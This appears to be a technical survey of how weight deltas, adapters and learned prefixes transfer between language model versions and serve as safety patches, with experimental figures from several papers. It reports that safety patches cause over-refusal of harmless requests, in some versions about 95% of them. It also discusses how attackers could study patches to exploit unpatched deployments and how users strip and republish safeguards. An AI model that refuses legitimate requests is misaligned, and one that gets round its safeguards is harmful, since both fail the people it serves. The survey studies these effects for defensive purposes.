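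A host can compensate for weak refusals with safeguards outside the model. Microsoft, for example, filters content by default for models in its Azure service, although customers can opt out. The filter may block a request that the old weights would answer, and an attacker cannot discover this by studying the weights. The patch gap for a hosted model therefore depends on the whole service, not just the model version.

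The exposed Ollama servers are an imperfect example of this case. Their owners may never have intended to host models for strangers and are unlikely to have added filters. But Ollama's interface has no built-in login and can let visitors download and create models. An attacker with that much access could load a different model instead of finding a weakness in the one already there.

There appears to be no documented case of anyone using a model update to find weaknesses in older deployments. The unlearning experiments come closest, but the researchers there attacked models they had trained themselves. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the method doesn't work, because attackers have had easier options and hosts may not know how a user came up with a harmful request. Without such cases, the argument currently rests on laboratory results and on the comparison with software, where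 there is far more evidence.

### A copy on the user's own machine

When people run a model on their own computers, the comparison breaks down over who needs protection. A person who delays a browser update is the likely victim of the flaw, but a safety patch for a model is often meant to protect other people from the user, who decides whether to install it. Someone with harmful aims can keep the old version without needing an exploit, so the patch gap may never close.

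Casper and colleagues' contrast between GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b depends on this point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which significantly hinders many casual misusers. More determined people can use a stored copy or find one uploaded elsewhere.

Tse and colleagues account for this irreversibility by recommending that developers suspend or postpone the release of a model that crosses certain danger thresholds. If a model turns out to cross one after its weights are public, the developer can no longer suspend the release, and hosting sites and others have to respond. Tse and colleagues also recommend setting the thresholds lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a single release reaches everyone from ordinary users to groups with a developer's resources. The most skilled users can also remove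 a model's safeguards and republish it for people who could not remove them.

In this setting, disclosing the delta adds little danger. A misuser who has the old weights does not need to know what the patch fixed, and one who has only the new version can try to weaken its refusals directly. For these users, the analogy with patch diffing therefore overstates the harm of publishing a fix. It also overstates the benefit, because it depends on people wanting to install the fix.

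Many people who run open-weight models will want safety updates. A clinic that runs a model for its staff has good reason to want one that handles questions about self-harm more carefully, and a small business does not want customers to get its chatbot to give dangerous advice. For these operators, a safety update works much like any other patch. They have to learn that it exists and install it, and until they do, a customer who has studied the new version may know more about the old one's weaknesses than they do.

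## When a delta works on a different model version

A delta reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly only when someone adds it to the model it came from. Adding it to another version assumes that fine-tuning would have changed both versions in nearly the same way. Lin and colleagues put the assumption into symbols. Let m_s be the source, a pretrained model, and m_s′ its fine-tuned version. Let m_t be the target, a different pretrained version with the same shape, and m_t′ the model that fine-tuning it directly would produce. If

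m_s′ − m_s ≈ m_t′ − m_t

then adding the source's delta, Δ_s, to the target gives

m_t + Δ_s ≈ m_t′

Applying a delta to a different model version takes one addition per weight and no training. Moving a delta from an older version to a newer one is called recycling, and the reverse is called backporting, a term borrowed from software. Both appeal to developers, who would not have to repeat expensive fine-tuning for every release.

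### Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1

Lin and colleagues took the instruct deltas of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1 models and added each to the other version's pretrained model. Five of their six tests appear below.

| Model | IFEval (following instructions) | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
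| Llama 3.1, pretrained | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 with the 3.0 delta | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1, official instruct model | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.0, pretrained | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 | 66.7 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.0 with the 3.1 delta | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.0, official instruct model | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 31.5 |

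With the Llama 3.0 delta added, the Llama 3.1 base model followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own Llama 3.1 instruct model. It scored only 29.9 on MATH, against 50.3 for the instruct model. But the Llama 3.0 instruct model scores 28.8, so the delta gave the 3.1 model about as much mathematical skill as it had given the 3.0 model. Meta's fine-tuning for 3.1 evidently improved mathematics much more, and most of that improvement carried over when the researchers added the 3.1 delta to the 3.0 base model.

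Side effects carried over too. The 3.0 delta lowered the MMLU score by 1.8 points on Llama 3.0 and by 1.7 on Llama 3.1. Someone who reuses a delta for one behaviour therefore also gets the other changes made by the fine-tuning. The effects do not always match so closely. The 3.1 delta raised the GPQA score by 9.4 points on Llama 3.1 but by only 3.6 on Llama 3.0.

Deltas from other developers also worked. The delta from Tülu 3.1, another fine-tuned model built on Llama 3.1, raised the pretrained Llama 3.0's scores from 34.5 to 82.6 on IFEval and from 55.6 to 85.8 on GSM8K.

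These conditions are favourable because the two pretrained Llama models score within two points of each other on all six tests and are probably closely related. Lin and colleagues did not report how far apart the models' weights are.

A developer updating a model that people already use will usually start from an instruct model, not a pretrained one. Lin and colleagues tested this case by fine-tuning Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, with about 15,000 examples each, then adding each delta to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the Turkish score rose from 27.7 to 43.2, exactly matching the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. Malagasy rose from 27.6 to 32.3. Sinhala fell from 33.0 to 32.3, but Llama 3.1 already scored higher in Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, so there was little for the delta to improve.

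None of these tests used harmful requests. An instruct model's delta presumably includes its refusal training, but Lin and colleagues did not check whether the combined models refuse the same requests as the official ones.

### Five checkpoints of one model

To find out when transfer fails, Lin and colleagues turned to OLMo 2, a model with seven billion weights whose developers published checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. Pretraining had two stages. The first used general web text, and the second used higher-quality web pages and specialised material meant to improve science and mathematics. The researchers picked three checkpoints from the first stage, at 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 training steps, and two from the second, at 6,000 and 12,000 steps. They fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and then tried every delta on every other checkpoint. The GSM8K scores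 were:

| Delta added | Checkpoint 1 (early stage 1) | Checkpoint 2 (middle of stage 1) | Checkpoint 3 (end of stage 1) | Checkpoint 4 (middle of stage 2) | Checkpoint 5 (end of stage 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From checkpoint 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From checkpoint 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From checkpoint 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
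| From checkpoint 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From checkpoint 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Its own (direct fine-tuning) | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Deltas transfer well between the two late checkpoints, 4 and 5. Adding checkpoint 4's delta to checkpoint 5 raises its score from 65.5 to 77.1, slightly more than checkpoint 5 gains from its own fine-tuning. But adding checkpoint 1's delta to checkpoint 4 cuts its score from 64.5 to 27.5, even though the same delta would raise checkpoint 1's score to 45.1.

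The number of training steps between two checkpoints does not predict whether a delta from one will work on the other. Checkpoints 1 and 2 are 300,000 steps apart, and each one's delta helps the other a little. Checkpoints 3 and 4 are only 6,000 steps apart, but the training data changed between them and the GSM8K score rose by 40 points. Deltas from the later checkpoints do not help checkpoint 3, but its delta gives them a modest gain.

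Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are close together, and that stronger models make better use of a transferred delta. Their experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the two strongest checkpoints also came from the same stage of pretraining, only 6,000 steps apart. The damage also depended on the test. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the delta from checkpoint 1 raised checkpoint 4's score from 11.6 to 19.2.

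Some behaviours seem to transfer between stages more easily than others. When the researchers added the delta of the finished OLMo 2 instruct model to checkpoint 3, the checkpoint's IFEval score rose from 15.7 to 68.3, not far below the finished model's 75.6, but its GSM8K score reached only 40.2, against 85.3. They also added the delta to a very early checkpoint that scored 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing among four answers. Its IFEval score barely moved, from 12.2 to 13.3. A delta apparently depends on some abilities that the receiving model must already have.

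If the user can train the model, fine-tuning can fix a bad fit. Checkpoint 5 scored only 19.6 with the delta from checkpoint 1, but the usual fine-tuning on mathematics raised its score to 78.6. The same fine-tuning without the delta raised it to 75.5.

### Linear mode connectivity

The explanation that Lin and colleagues favour is linear mode connectivity. Think of every possible setting of a model's weights as a location, and of the model's error there as the altitude. A straight line between two models then passes through blends of their weights:

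w(a) = (1 − a)w₁ + a·w₂, with a running from 0 to 1

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines the error barrier between two networks as

barrier = highest error on the line − average error of the two endpoints

Suppose two models get 10% and 12% of questions wrong, and the worst blend of their weights, an even mix, gets 45% wrong. The two models average 11% errors, so the barrier between them is 45 − 11 = 34 percentage points. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected, and any blend works about as well as the originals.

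In the 2019 experiments, researchers copied a partly trained network and trained each copy further on the same data in a different order. *Model Merging* (2026) summarises the result as showing that standard vision models become stable early in training, and that copies separated after that point end up in the same linearly connected region. This is one reason to expect deltas to transfer between models that share most of their training history, and to doubt that they will transfer between models trained separately from the start.

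Lin and colleagues inferred whether two OLMo checkpoints were connected from whether deltas transferred between them. They did not measure the barriers between checkpoints, so their results are consistent with the explanation but don't test it. A test would measure the barriers first and use them to predict which transfers succeed.

### An illustration with two weights

A calculation on a toy model with two weights and a very simple loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) shows why some of the distance between model versions matters and the rest doesn't. It illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove anything about Llama or OLMo.

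Let w* be the best setting of the weights for some task, and let the loss be

L(w) = ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

This is a bowl with its lowest point at w*. The matrix H is its curvature, which says how steeply the loss rises in each direction. One training step with step size η changes the weights by −ηH(w − w*), so it multiplies the remaining gap, w − w*, by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix. After k steps, training has multiplied the gap by

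A = (I − ηH)^k

The fine-tuned weights are therefore w* + A(w − w*), and subtracting the starting weights gives the delta:

Δ = (I − A)(w* − w)

This holds for both the source, w_s, and the target, w_t. The transfer error is the difference between the target with the borrowed delta and the target after its own fine-tuning. The target's starting weights and w* both cancel out:

Δ_s − Δ_t = (I − A)(w_t − w_s)

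Now let H = diag(1, 0), which means that the task depends on the first weight and not at all on the second. With η = 0.5 and k = 2, A has the entries 0.5² = 0.25 and 1² = 1 on its diagonal, so I − A has 0.75 and 0. Put the source at (0, 0), the target at (0.2, 3) and the best value of the first weight at 1. Then, for the first weight:

- the source's delta is 0.75 × (1 − 0) = 0.75
- the target's own delta would be 0.75 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6
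- the transfer error is 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15

The second weight differs by 3 between the two models but adds nothing to the error, because fine-tuning on this task doesn't change it. Two versions can therefore differ greatly in ways that don't affect how well a given delta transfers. Something similar may have happened with OLMo, where a few thousand training steps on material that included mathematics disrupted the exchange of mathematics deltas more than hundreds of thousands of steps on web text did.

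An error in this sense isn't always harmful. The borrowed delta takes the first weight to 0.95, closer to the ideal value of 1 than the 0.8 it would reach through its own two steps of training. But if the target had started at 0.9, the same delta would overshoot to 1.65 and raise the loss from 0.005 to about 0.21. That target's own delta would be only 0.075, too small to move the source much. The OLMo results show the same asymmetry, with early deltas harming late checkpoints and late deltas doing little for early ones.

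The toy example assumes that both models have the same bowl-shaped loss, but real networks may not. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) points out that a delta's effect depends on the shape of the loss around the model that receives it. Connectivity between the two models isn't enough for a good fit either. A bowl has no ridge between any two of its points, yet the delta in the second example still overshoots.

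### Adapters after an update

A LoRA adapter is also a delta, so it faces the same problem whenever the base model changes. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a series of updates by further pretraining Llama 3.1 8B in turn on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news. An adapter trained for MMLU on the original model did worse on every updated version, though still better than no adapter. Of the updated versions, it did best on the last, which had received the most extra training. The researchers suggest that news resembles the original pretraining data more than the other material, which would fit the idea that the kind of change matters more than the amount.

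The strength of the delta also matters. In another test, Xu and colleagues combined an old adapter with the change that an update had made to the base model, and varied the strength of each. Accuracy in sorting newsgroup posts by topic was 35.6% with both at full strength, but 77.2% with the adapter at 1.9 times its original strength and the base model's change at 0.6 times. A single failed attempt at full strength is therefore poor evidence that a delta cannot transfer. However, finding the right settings requires test examples from the task, which someone who only downloads an adapter may not have.

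This problem already arises on phones. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple replaced or updated the language model on its devices at least three times in the year to June 2026, and that the company's documentation ties each adapter to a particular version. The researchers trained a personal adapter for each of 19 users on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to predict how that user would tag films. When they copied the adapters to a later version with the same architecture, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average, and 18 of the 19 users got worse results. The adapters loaded without errors, so nothing would have alerted a user to the drop in accuracy.

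*Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) finds that further pretraining mainly changes the knowledge stored in a model's feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. The attention layers, which relate words to one another, change much less. Updates may therefore interfere most with the parts of an adapter that act on feed-forward layers.

### Matching up the units of two models

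Two models can have the same shape and behave similarly but store what they have learned in different places. For example, one network might use its first internal unit to detect stripes and its second to detect curves, while another has them in the opposite order. A delta that sharpens the stripe detector in the first network would alter the curve detector in the second.

The order of the units has no effect on what a network computes, as long as the connections move with them. If W₁ holds the weights leading into a layer of units and W₂ those leading out, then for any permutation matrix P, which only changes the order of things, the weights

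W₁′ = PW₁ and W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

produce the same output as before. Re-basin methods search for an order that makes one model's weights resemble the other's as closely as possible. The name comes from the low-error region, or basin, that the two models should then share. For transfer, only the delta needs reordering before someone adds it to the target.

Language models and many image models are transformers, whose attention layers divide their work among parallel groups of units called heads. Simple reordering could mix units from different heads and change what the model computes. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called TransFusion that avoids this by first pairing whole heads and then reordering the units within each pair. TransFusion needs only the weights of the two models and no data. It finds the order once for each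 pair of models and can then reuse it for any number of deltas.

The TransFusion experiments used two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The versions have the same architecture but different pretraining data. Simply adding a delta for reading house numbers lowered the new model's accuracy from 46% to 24%. With TransFusion's reordering, accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points instead. The gains on satellite images, traffic signs and textures were 5.0, 1.1 and 0.2 points, and those on four text classification tasks ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 points. TransFusion thus prevented most of the harm but transferred little of the skill, since the models that supplied the deltas scored well above 95% on three of the four image tasks.

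A possible reason is that models don't store the same features in neat one-to-one units. What one unit does in the first model may be spread over several in the second, and no reordering can correct for that. Later methods use a few examples from the task to find a better match:

- GradFix, the method in the gradient-sign masking paper, calculates how the target's own training would begin and drops the parts of the delta that point the opposite way.
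- THESEUS, from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, runs both models on the same examples and finds the rotation that best lines up their internal signals. It then rotates the delta accordingly.
- BiCo, from Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, starts from the fact that each training step changes a layer by the product of its input and an error signal at its output. It therefore lines up both of these between the models.

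Son and colleagues compared all of these methods on eight image classification tasks, again with two CLIP models of the same shape. The target model averaged 62.2% without any delta.

| Method | What it needs from the task | Change in average accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | Nothing | −7.95 |
| TransFusion | Nothing | +1.55 |
| THESEUS | Five examples per class | +6.69 |
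| GradFix | Five examples per class | +8.64 |
| BiCo | Five examples per class | +17.81 |
| Fine-tuning the target directly | The training set | +30.69 |

In a similar comparison by Rinaldi and colleagues, THESEUS gained 13.4 points with five examples per class and narrowly beat GradFix. They chose the best strength for each delta on separate validation data, while Son and colleagues applied BiCo without tuning the strength. With a tuned strength, plain addition raised the average by 0.28 points instead of lowering it by 7.95. This is hardly a success, because even a useless delta does little harm when its strength is close to zero. The best method in either comparison recovered little more than half of what direct fine-tuning achieves. Transfer between the two Llama versions, which needed no alignment, worked far better.

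### Models with different shapes

A delta can't simply be added to a model whose weight matrices are a different size. Rotation can still work, because the calculation that lines up two sets of signals also works when one set is larger. Rinaldi and colleagues used THESEUS to move deltas from T5-3B, a Google language model with three billion weights, to the smaller T5-Large, then trained a simple classifier on top of the frozen target. The deltas raised average accuracy on five language tasks from 57.9% to 79.9% when training data were scarce. With five times as many examples, the gain shrank from 22 points to 3.9, since the classifier could then learn most of the task without the delta.

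They also ran a control on image models of different widths. A random delta put through the same alignment improved accuracy by less than half a point, whereas a real one improved it by 5.8 to 7.9 points. The benefit therefore came from what the delta contained rather than simply from changing the weights.

Adapter methods often take another route, through the singular value decomposition. This is a way of writing any weight matrix as

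W = UΣVᵀ

where the columns of V are directions in the layer's input, the columns of U are directions in its output, and the diagonal matrix Σ says how strongly the layer connects each pair. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, designed an adapter that keeps the base model's directions and learns only how to change the strengths of the largest 320. To move it, they project the change onto the directions of the new model, and they use only the layers where the two models' directions are similar enough. The method needs no training data.

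The main tests involved image generators and adapters that imitate an artistic style. One adapter was moved from Stable Diffusion v1.5 to a smaller version of the same model. It scored 0.307 on an estimate of how much people would like the images, compared with 0.296 for an adapter trained directly on the smaller model. An ordinary LoRA adapter fell from 0.315 to 0.247 when transferred with the same kind of projection. Other transfers lost more, including up to 13% of the variety among the generated images.

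The restriction that makes a LoRA-X adapter portable requires its creator to plan for transfer before training, so the method is of limited use for the many ordinary adapters already online. Transfer also depends on how closely the two models are related. By Farhadzadeh and colleagues' measure, it is considerably harder between Stable Diffusion v1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL, than between either model and its close relatives.

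Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, tried to move ordinary LoRA adapters between different families of language models (Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma). Their method calculates the main directions of each weight matrix in both models, finds the linear map that best aligns the two sets, and projects the adapter through it. This takes less than 20 minutes on a modest graphics card and requires no data. They tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

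If deltas could move freely between model families, one file could affect models from many developers. Xia and colleagues report an average relative gain of 0.848% for transferred adapters, nearly as much as the 0.976% for adapters trained directly on the target. But the 16 results in their main table average 0.67% for transferred adapters and 1.32% for directly trained ones, so transfer gave about half the gain of training. Two results, both on the same set of science questions, account for four-fifths of the total gain, and 12 of the 16 differ from the unmodified model by no more than 0.3%. The directly trained adapters were also a weak baseline, since several made the model worse. A random adapter put through the same alignment would have been a useful control here too. The experiment shows that a transferred adapter usually does no harm, but it provides little evidence that skills move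 between families.

Some upgrades make it impossible to copy a delta to the new model. Between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, the number of layers fell from 36 to 32, three-quarters of the attention layers changed to a different type, and the vocabulary grew from about 152,000 entries to 248,000. Chen and colleagues built a system, Heirloom, that transfers the behaviour instead of the weights. It records the old personalised model's answers to a set of inputs and trains a new adapter to give the same answers. In film tagging, accuracy stayed at its previous level across three such upgrades, and one migration took 38 minutes on a phone. Unlike adding a published delta, this method requires a working copy of the old model and some training on the new one. Still, incompatible weights alone won't stop someone from carrying a behaviour over to a new model.

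The experiments with adapters, re-basin and projection did not measure refusals either. They used tasks such as classifying images, answering quiz questions and tagging films. Average accuracy is a reasonable measure of success on those tasks, but it would be a weaker guide to refusals because it can change little even when many individual answers change. When Chen and colleagues copied their film-tagging adapters to the newer Qwen3-4B, average accuracy fell by only 7.2 points, but the new model got wrong 23% of the items that the old one had tagged correctly. A safety patch that transferred this well could leave a model refusing nearly as often as before, but refusing different requests.

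## Safety patches distributed as small updates

Arif and colleagues note that major versions of a model typically come out once or twice a year, so users can live with a known safety flaw for months if the vendor waits for the next release to fix it. Replacing a whole model to correct one behaviour is also cumbersome. The seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 is about 13 gigabytes and takes 19 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Their patch for this model is 4.7 megabytes and downloads in under a second.

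Users also weaken safety themselves, usually without meaning to. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five instruct models on ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. The average attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. A company that fine-tunes its model whenever it collects new data would have to repair this damage each time. A small file that it could add again would save most of that work.

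### A learned prefix

Arif and colleagues' policy patch is a learned prefix, not a weight delta. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. The patch is 50 extra lists that don't correspond to any real words, and the software places them in front of every input. In Llama 2, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800 in all.

The prefix is trained in two stages, with a safer model as the teacher. The first stage adjusts the prefix until the patched model imitates the teacher's answers. The second uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the teacher and an unsafe one from the unpatched model, and adjusts the prefix to make the safe one more likely. The first stage alone kept the text fluent but did little for safety, while the second alone improved safety but damaged the text.

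The researchers tested the patch on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. It cut the share of prompts for which Llama 2 produced at least one toxic continuation from 92.5% to 18.3%, while the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slipped only from 45.7 to 45.1. The share fell further for the multilingual model Aya-23, from 88.3% to 1.7%, but its MMLU score dropped by 5.4 points. A rank-1 adapter trained on the same data reduced toxicity in Llama 2 as much as the prefix did, but needed 12 times as many parameters.

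Arif and colleagues fine-tuned three models to be compliant. These models answered 68–70% of harmful requests before being patched for refusal and none afterwards. A model that refused every request would also answer none of the harmful ones, and the researchers do not report how the patched models handled harmless requests. On harmful requests, the perplexity of each patched model's answers matched its teacher's to four decimal places, probably because both gave much the same stock refusals.

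These prefixes are harder to combine than software patches, which users expect to leave earlier fixes intact. When a patch for toxicity was averaged with one for gender bias, Llama 2 produced toxic text for every test prompt, as it had with no patch. Training a single prefix on toxicity and then on bias, with some of the toxicity examples mixed back in, lowered the toxic rate to 58%, compared with 43% for the toxicity patch alone. Training that prefix further to refuse harmful requests raised the rate to 85%.

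### Adding back lost refusals

Researchers had already built safety patches out of weight deltas. In 2024, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria introduced RESTA, which takes an aligned model and a copy whose safety someone has deliberately weakened, and subtracts one from the other:

δ = θ_aligned − θ_weakened

The result should contain what the copy lost. To repair a model that has become less safe through fine-tuning, the user adds δ to its weights at a chosen strength γ:

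θ_patched = θ_fine-tuned + γδ

Later tests give conflicting results on how much RESTA harms a model's other abilities. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small instruct models on data that included some unsafe examples. RESTA cut the attack success rate from 60.6% to 5.2% for the Llama model and from 48.9% to 6.5% for the Gemma model. But their instruction-following scores fell by 16 and 21 points, to well below those of the models before any fine-tuning.

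*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) applied RESTA at the same strength to eight models that other people had derived from Llama 3.2 1B. Safety scores rose by 5.9 points on a scale of 100, and knowledge and reasoning scores fell by only 0.5. But these models averaged 7.3 out of 100 on knowledge and reasoning before the patch, so those scores had little room to fall. The larger losses are probably a better guide to what would happen to a capable model.

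SafeGene, by Wang and colleagues, starts from a similar contrast between an aligned model and a weakened copy, but stores the safety change as an adapter. They first attach a LoRA adapter to every layer of the weakened copy and train only the adapter, so that the copy learns to answer harmful requests the way the aligned model does. The training data also include harmless examples, to discourage changes to other behaviour.

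Next they drop the layers that seem least useful. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the copy with its new adapter and measure the average size of the signals that each layer produces. A layer's score is

c = max(0, μ_harmful − γμ_harmless)

where the two μ are the averages and γ sets the penalty for responding to harmless prompts. With γ = 1, a layer that averages 12 on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones scores 2. A layer that averages 9 and 10 scores 0 and drops out. Keeping the top 70% of the layers worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, than keeping them all or choosing 70% at random.

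The last step fits the adapter to a particular fine-tuned model. Each remaining layer ℓ gets one coefficient, α, which scales its part of the adapter:

ΔW_ℓ = α_ℓ B_ℓ A_ℓ

The coefficients start at 1, and a short round of training adjusts them using 64 harmful requests and 64 examples from the model's own task. This training made little difference. On one set of harmful requests, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B had an average attack success rate of 49.6%. The adapter lowered it to about 36% with every coefficient left at 1, and to 34.6% after training. People who download the patch could therefore skip the training and still get about nine-tenths of the benefit.

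SafeGene lowered the attack success rate by 11.5 points on average, to 28.4%, while accuracy on the four tasks stayed at about 90%. The gains varied widely between models, as these averages over the four tasks and three sets of harmful requests show:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | With SafeGene | Change from SafeGene, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% | −21.5 |
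| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% | −11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% | −10.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% | −9.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% | −4.4 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed GLM-4-9B's attack success rate, but the patch halved it, leaving the model safer than before fine-tuning. Qwen3-1.7B remained somewhat less safe than before fine-tuning, even with the patch. The patch returned Llama-3-8B to roughly its original level of safety, but the model still complied with more than a third of the harmful requests.

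These rates also depend heavily on which model classifies the answers. A moderation model classified those in the table. When Wang and colleagues gave 2,400 answers from the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B to a different model, it flagged 80 (3.3%) as harmful, and 11 after patching. SafeGene reduced harmful answers by both measures, but the moderation model's rate for the unpatched models was more than ten times as high.

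Wang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Accuracy on the four tasks is a poor substitute because a model can sort news stories perfectly and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

### Amplifying one direction

Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter requires no training. They run harmful and harmless prompts through an instruct model and record the vector, or list of numbers, that each layer produces at the end of the prompt. Subtracting the average vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction that separates the two. Let v be that direction, rescaled to length 1. The patch for a weight matrix W is then

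ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

where λ sets the strength. Without the patch, W turns an input x into the output Wx. Adding ΔW multiplies the part of the output that points along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest alone. With λ = 0.2 and v = (1, 0), for example, an output of (3, 4) becomes (3.6, 4). The model's internal signal that a request is harmful becomes stronger, which should make a refusal more likely.

ΔW is the product of one column and one row, so users can load it as a LoRA adapter of rank 1. For models with one or two billion weights, finding the directions takes a minute or two on a single graphics card. Han and Takahashi calculate the patch once for each instruct model and add the same file to every model fine-tuned from it. In those models the amplification is only approximate, because fine-tuning has changed W.

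They tested the patch on public models that they had also audited for safety. Fifteen benchmarks measure four things, each on a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is better. The safety and cyber scores reflect how often a model avoids complying with harmful requests in general and with requests for help with cyberattacks. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, and the general score measures knowledge and reasoning. The main version of the patch, which uses a separate direction for each layer, changed the average scores as follows:

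| Instruct model | Fine-tuned models tested | Safety | Cyber | Over-refusal score | General | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

Safety improved and over-refusal worsened in every group. The tradeoff was worst for the models with 27 billion weights. Their safety score rose from 52.7 to 58.3, above the original instruct model's 55.0, but the share of harmless test prompts they refused rose from about 59% to about two-thirds. Many of these prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, so refusals would be much rarer in everyday use. They would mainly affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, such as nurses asking about overdoses.

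Attack success alone is a bad measure of a safety patch. A different version of the patch, which uses one direction for all layers at full strength, raised the cyber score on the Qwen3-1.7B group by 26.8 points to 86.8 and had the highest safety score of the six versions. But the over-refusal score fell to 4.6, which means the models refused about 95% of harmless prompts.

Some of the over-refusal comes from the choice of harmless prompts. Han and Takahashi drew theirs from the same benchmarks they used to measure over-refusal and general ability, though they kept the test prompts separate. Subtracting the average for those prompts may push the model away from answering similar ones. They then replaced the harmless prompts with ordinary instructions for two models on which the patch had done badly. The over-refusal score, where higher is better, rose by 1.2 and 4.5 points instead of falling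 by 4.8 and 4.2, but the safety gain for one of the models shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. Two hand-picked models are too few to show that the change would help in general.

A single patch for a group of models suits some better than others. The average over the four measures fell by 1.1 to 2.0 points for three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives and rose by 6.5 points for another. Across all eight, RESTA and the new patch produced the same average gain of 2.3 points. RESTA improved safety by 5.9 points, compared with 8.5 for the new patch, but raised the over-refusal score by 1.6. A developer worried about refusing legitimate requests might therefore prefer RESTA, although its delta is as large as the model.

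Small differences between these scores are unreliable. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. For the three smaller groups, relying on a single judge could turn the measured safety gain into a loss. The harmful prompts were also fixed in advance, so the results do not show how well the patch would work against someone who keeps rewording a request.

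### Correcting someone else's adapter

An adapter from a public site can weaken a model's refusals or fail to supply any. People who download one rarely have its training data or a set of harmful requests with suitable refusals, so they usually can't retrain it. They can instead correct the adapter's weights before loading it.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues do this with CSULoRA, short for "closest safe update". They subtract a model's pretrained weights from its instruct weights and treat the main directions of the difference as those of safety training. An adapter's change to a weight matrix then splits into four parts. One part follows the safety directions in both the layer's input and its output, two follow them on one side only, and the last on neither. The first part stays as it is. The method multiplies each of the others by

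1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

where E is the part's energy, the sum of its squared entries. E_ref is the energy of the part that follows the safety directions on both sides, plus 5% of the total. Suppose that part has an energy of 4 and the others have 1, 1 and 4. The total is 10, so E_ref is 4.5. The two parts with an energy of 1 keep about 82% of their size, and the one with an energy of 4 keeps about 53%. The parts that dominate the adapter therefore shrink most. A final step compresses the result to the adapter's original rank.

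CSULoRA takes no training, and in its own tests it cut the attack success rate from 60.6% to 1.7% for the Llama model and from 48.9% to 1.4% for the Gemma model. Instruction-following scores fell 3.8 points for Llama and rose 1.4 points for Gemma. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, and the tests did not measure over-refusal. The method also assumes that the difference between pretrained and instruct weights mostly represents safety, but that difference includes everything else the model learned after pretraining, such as better mathematics.

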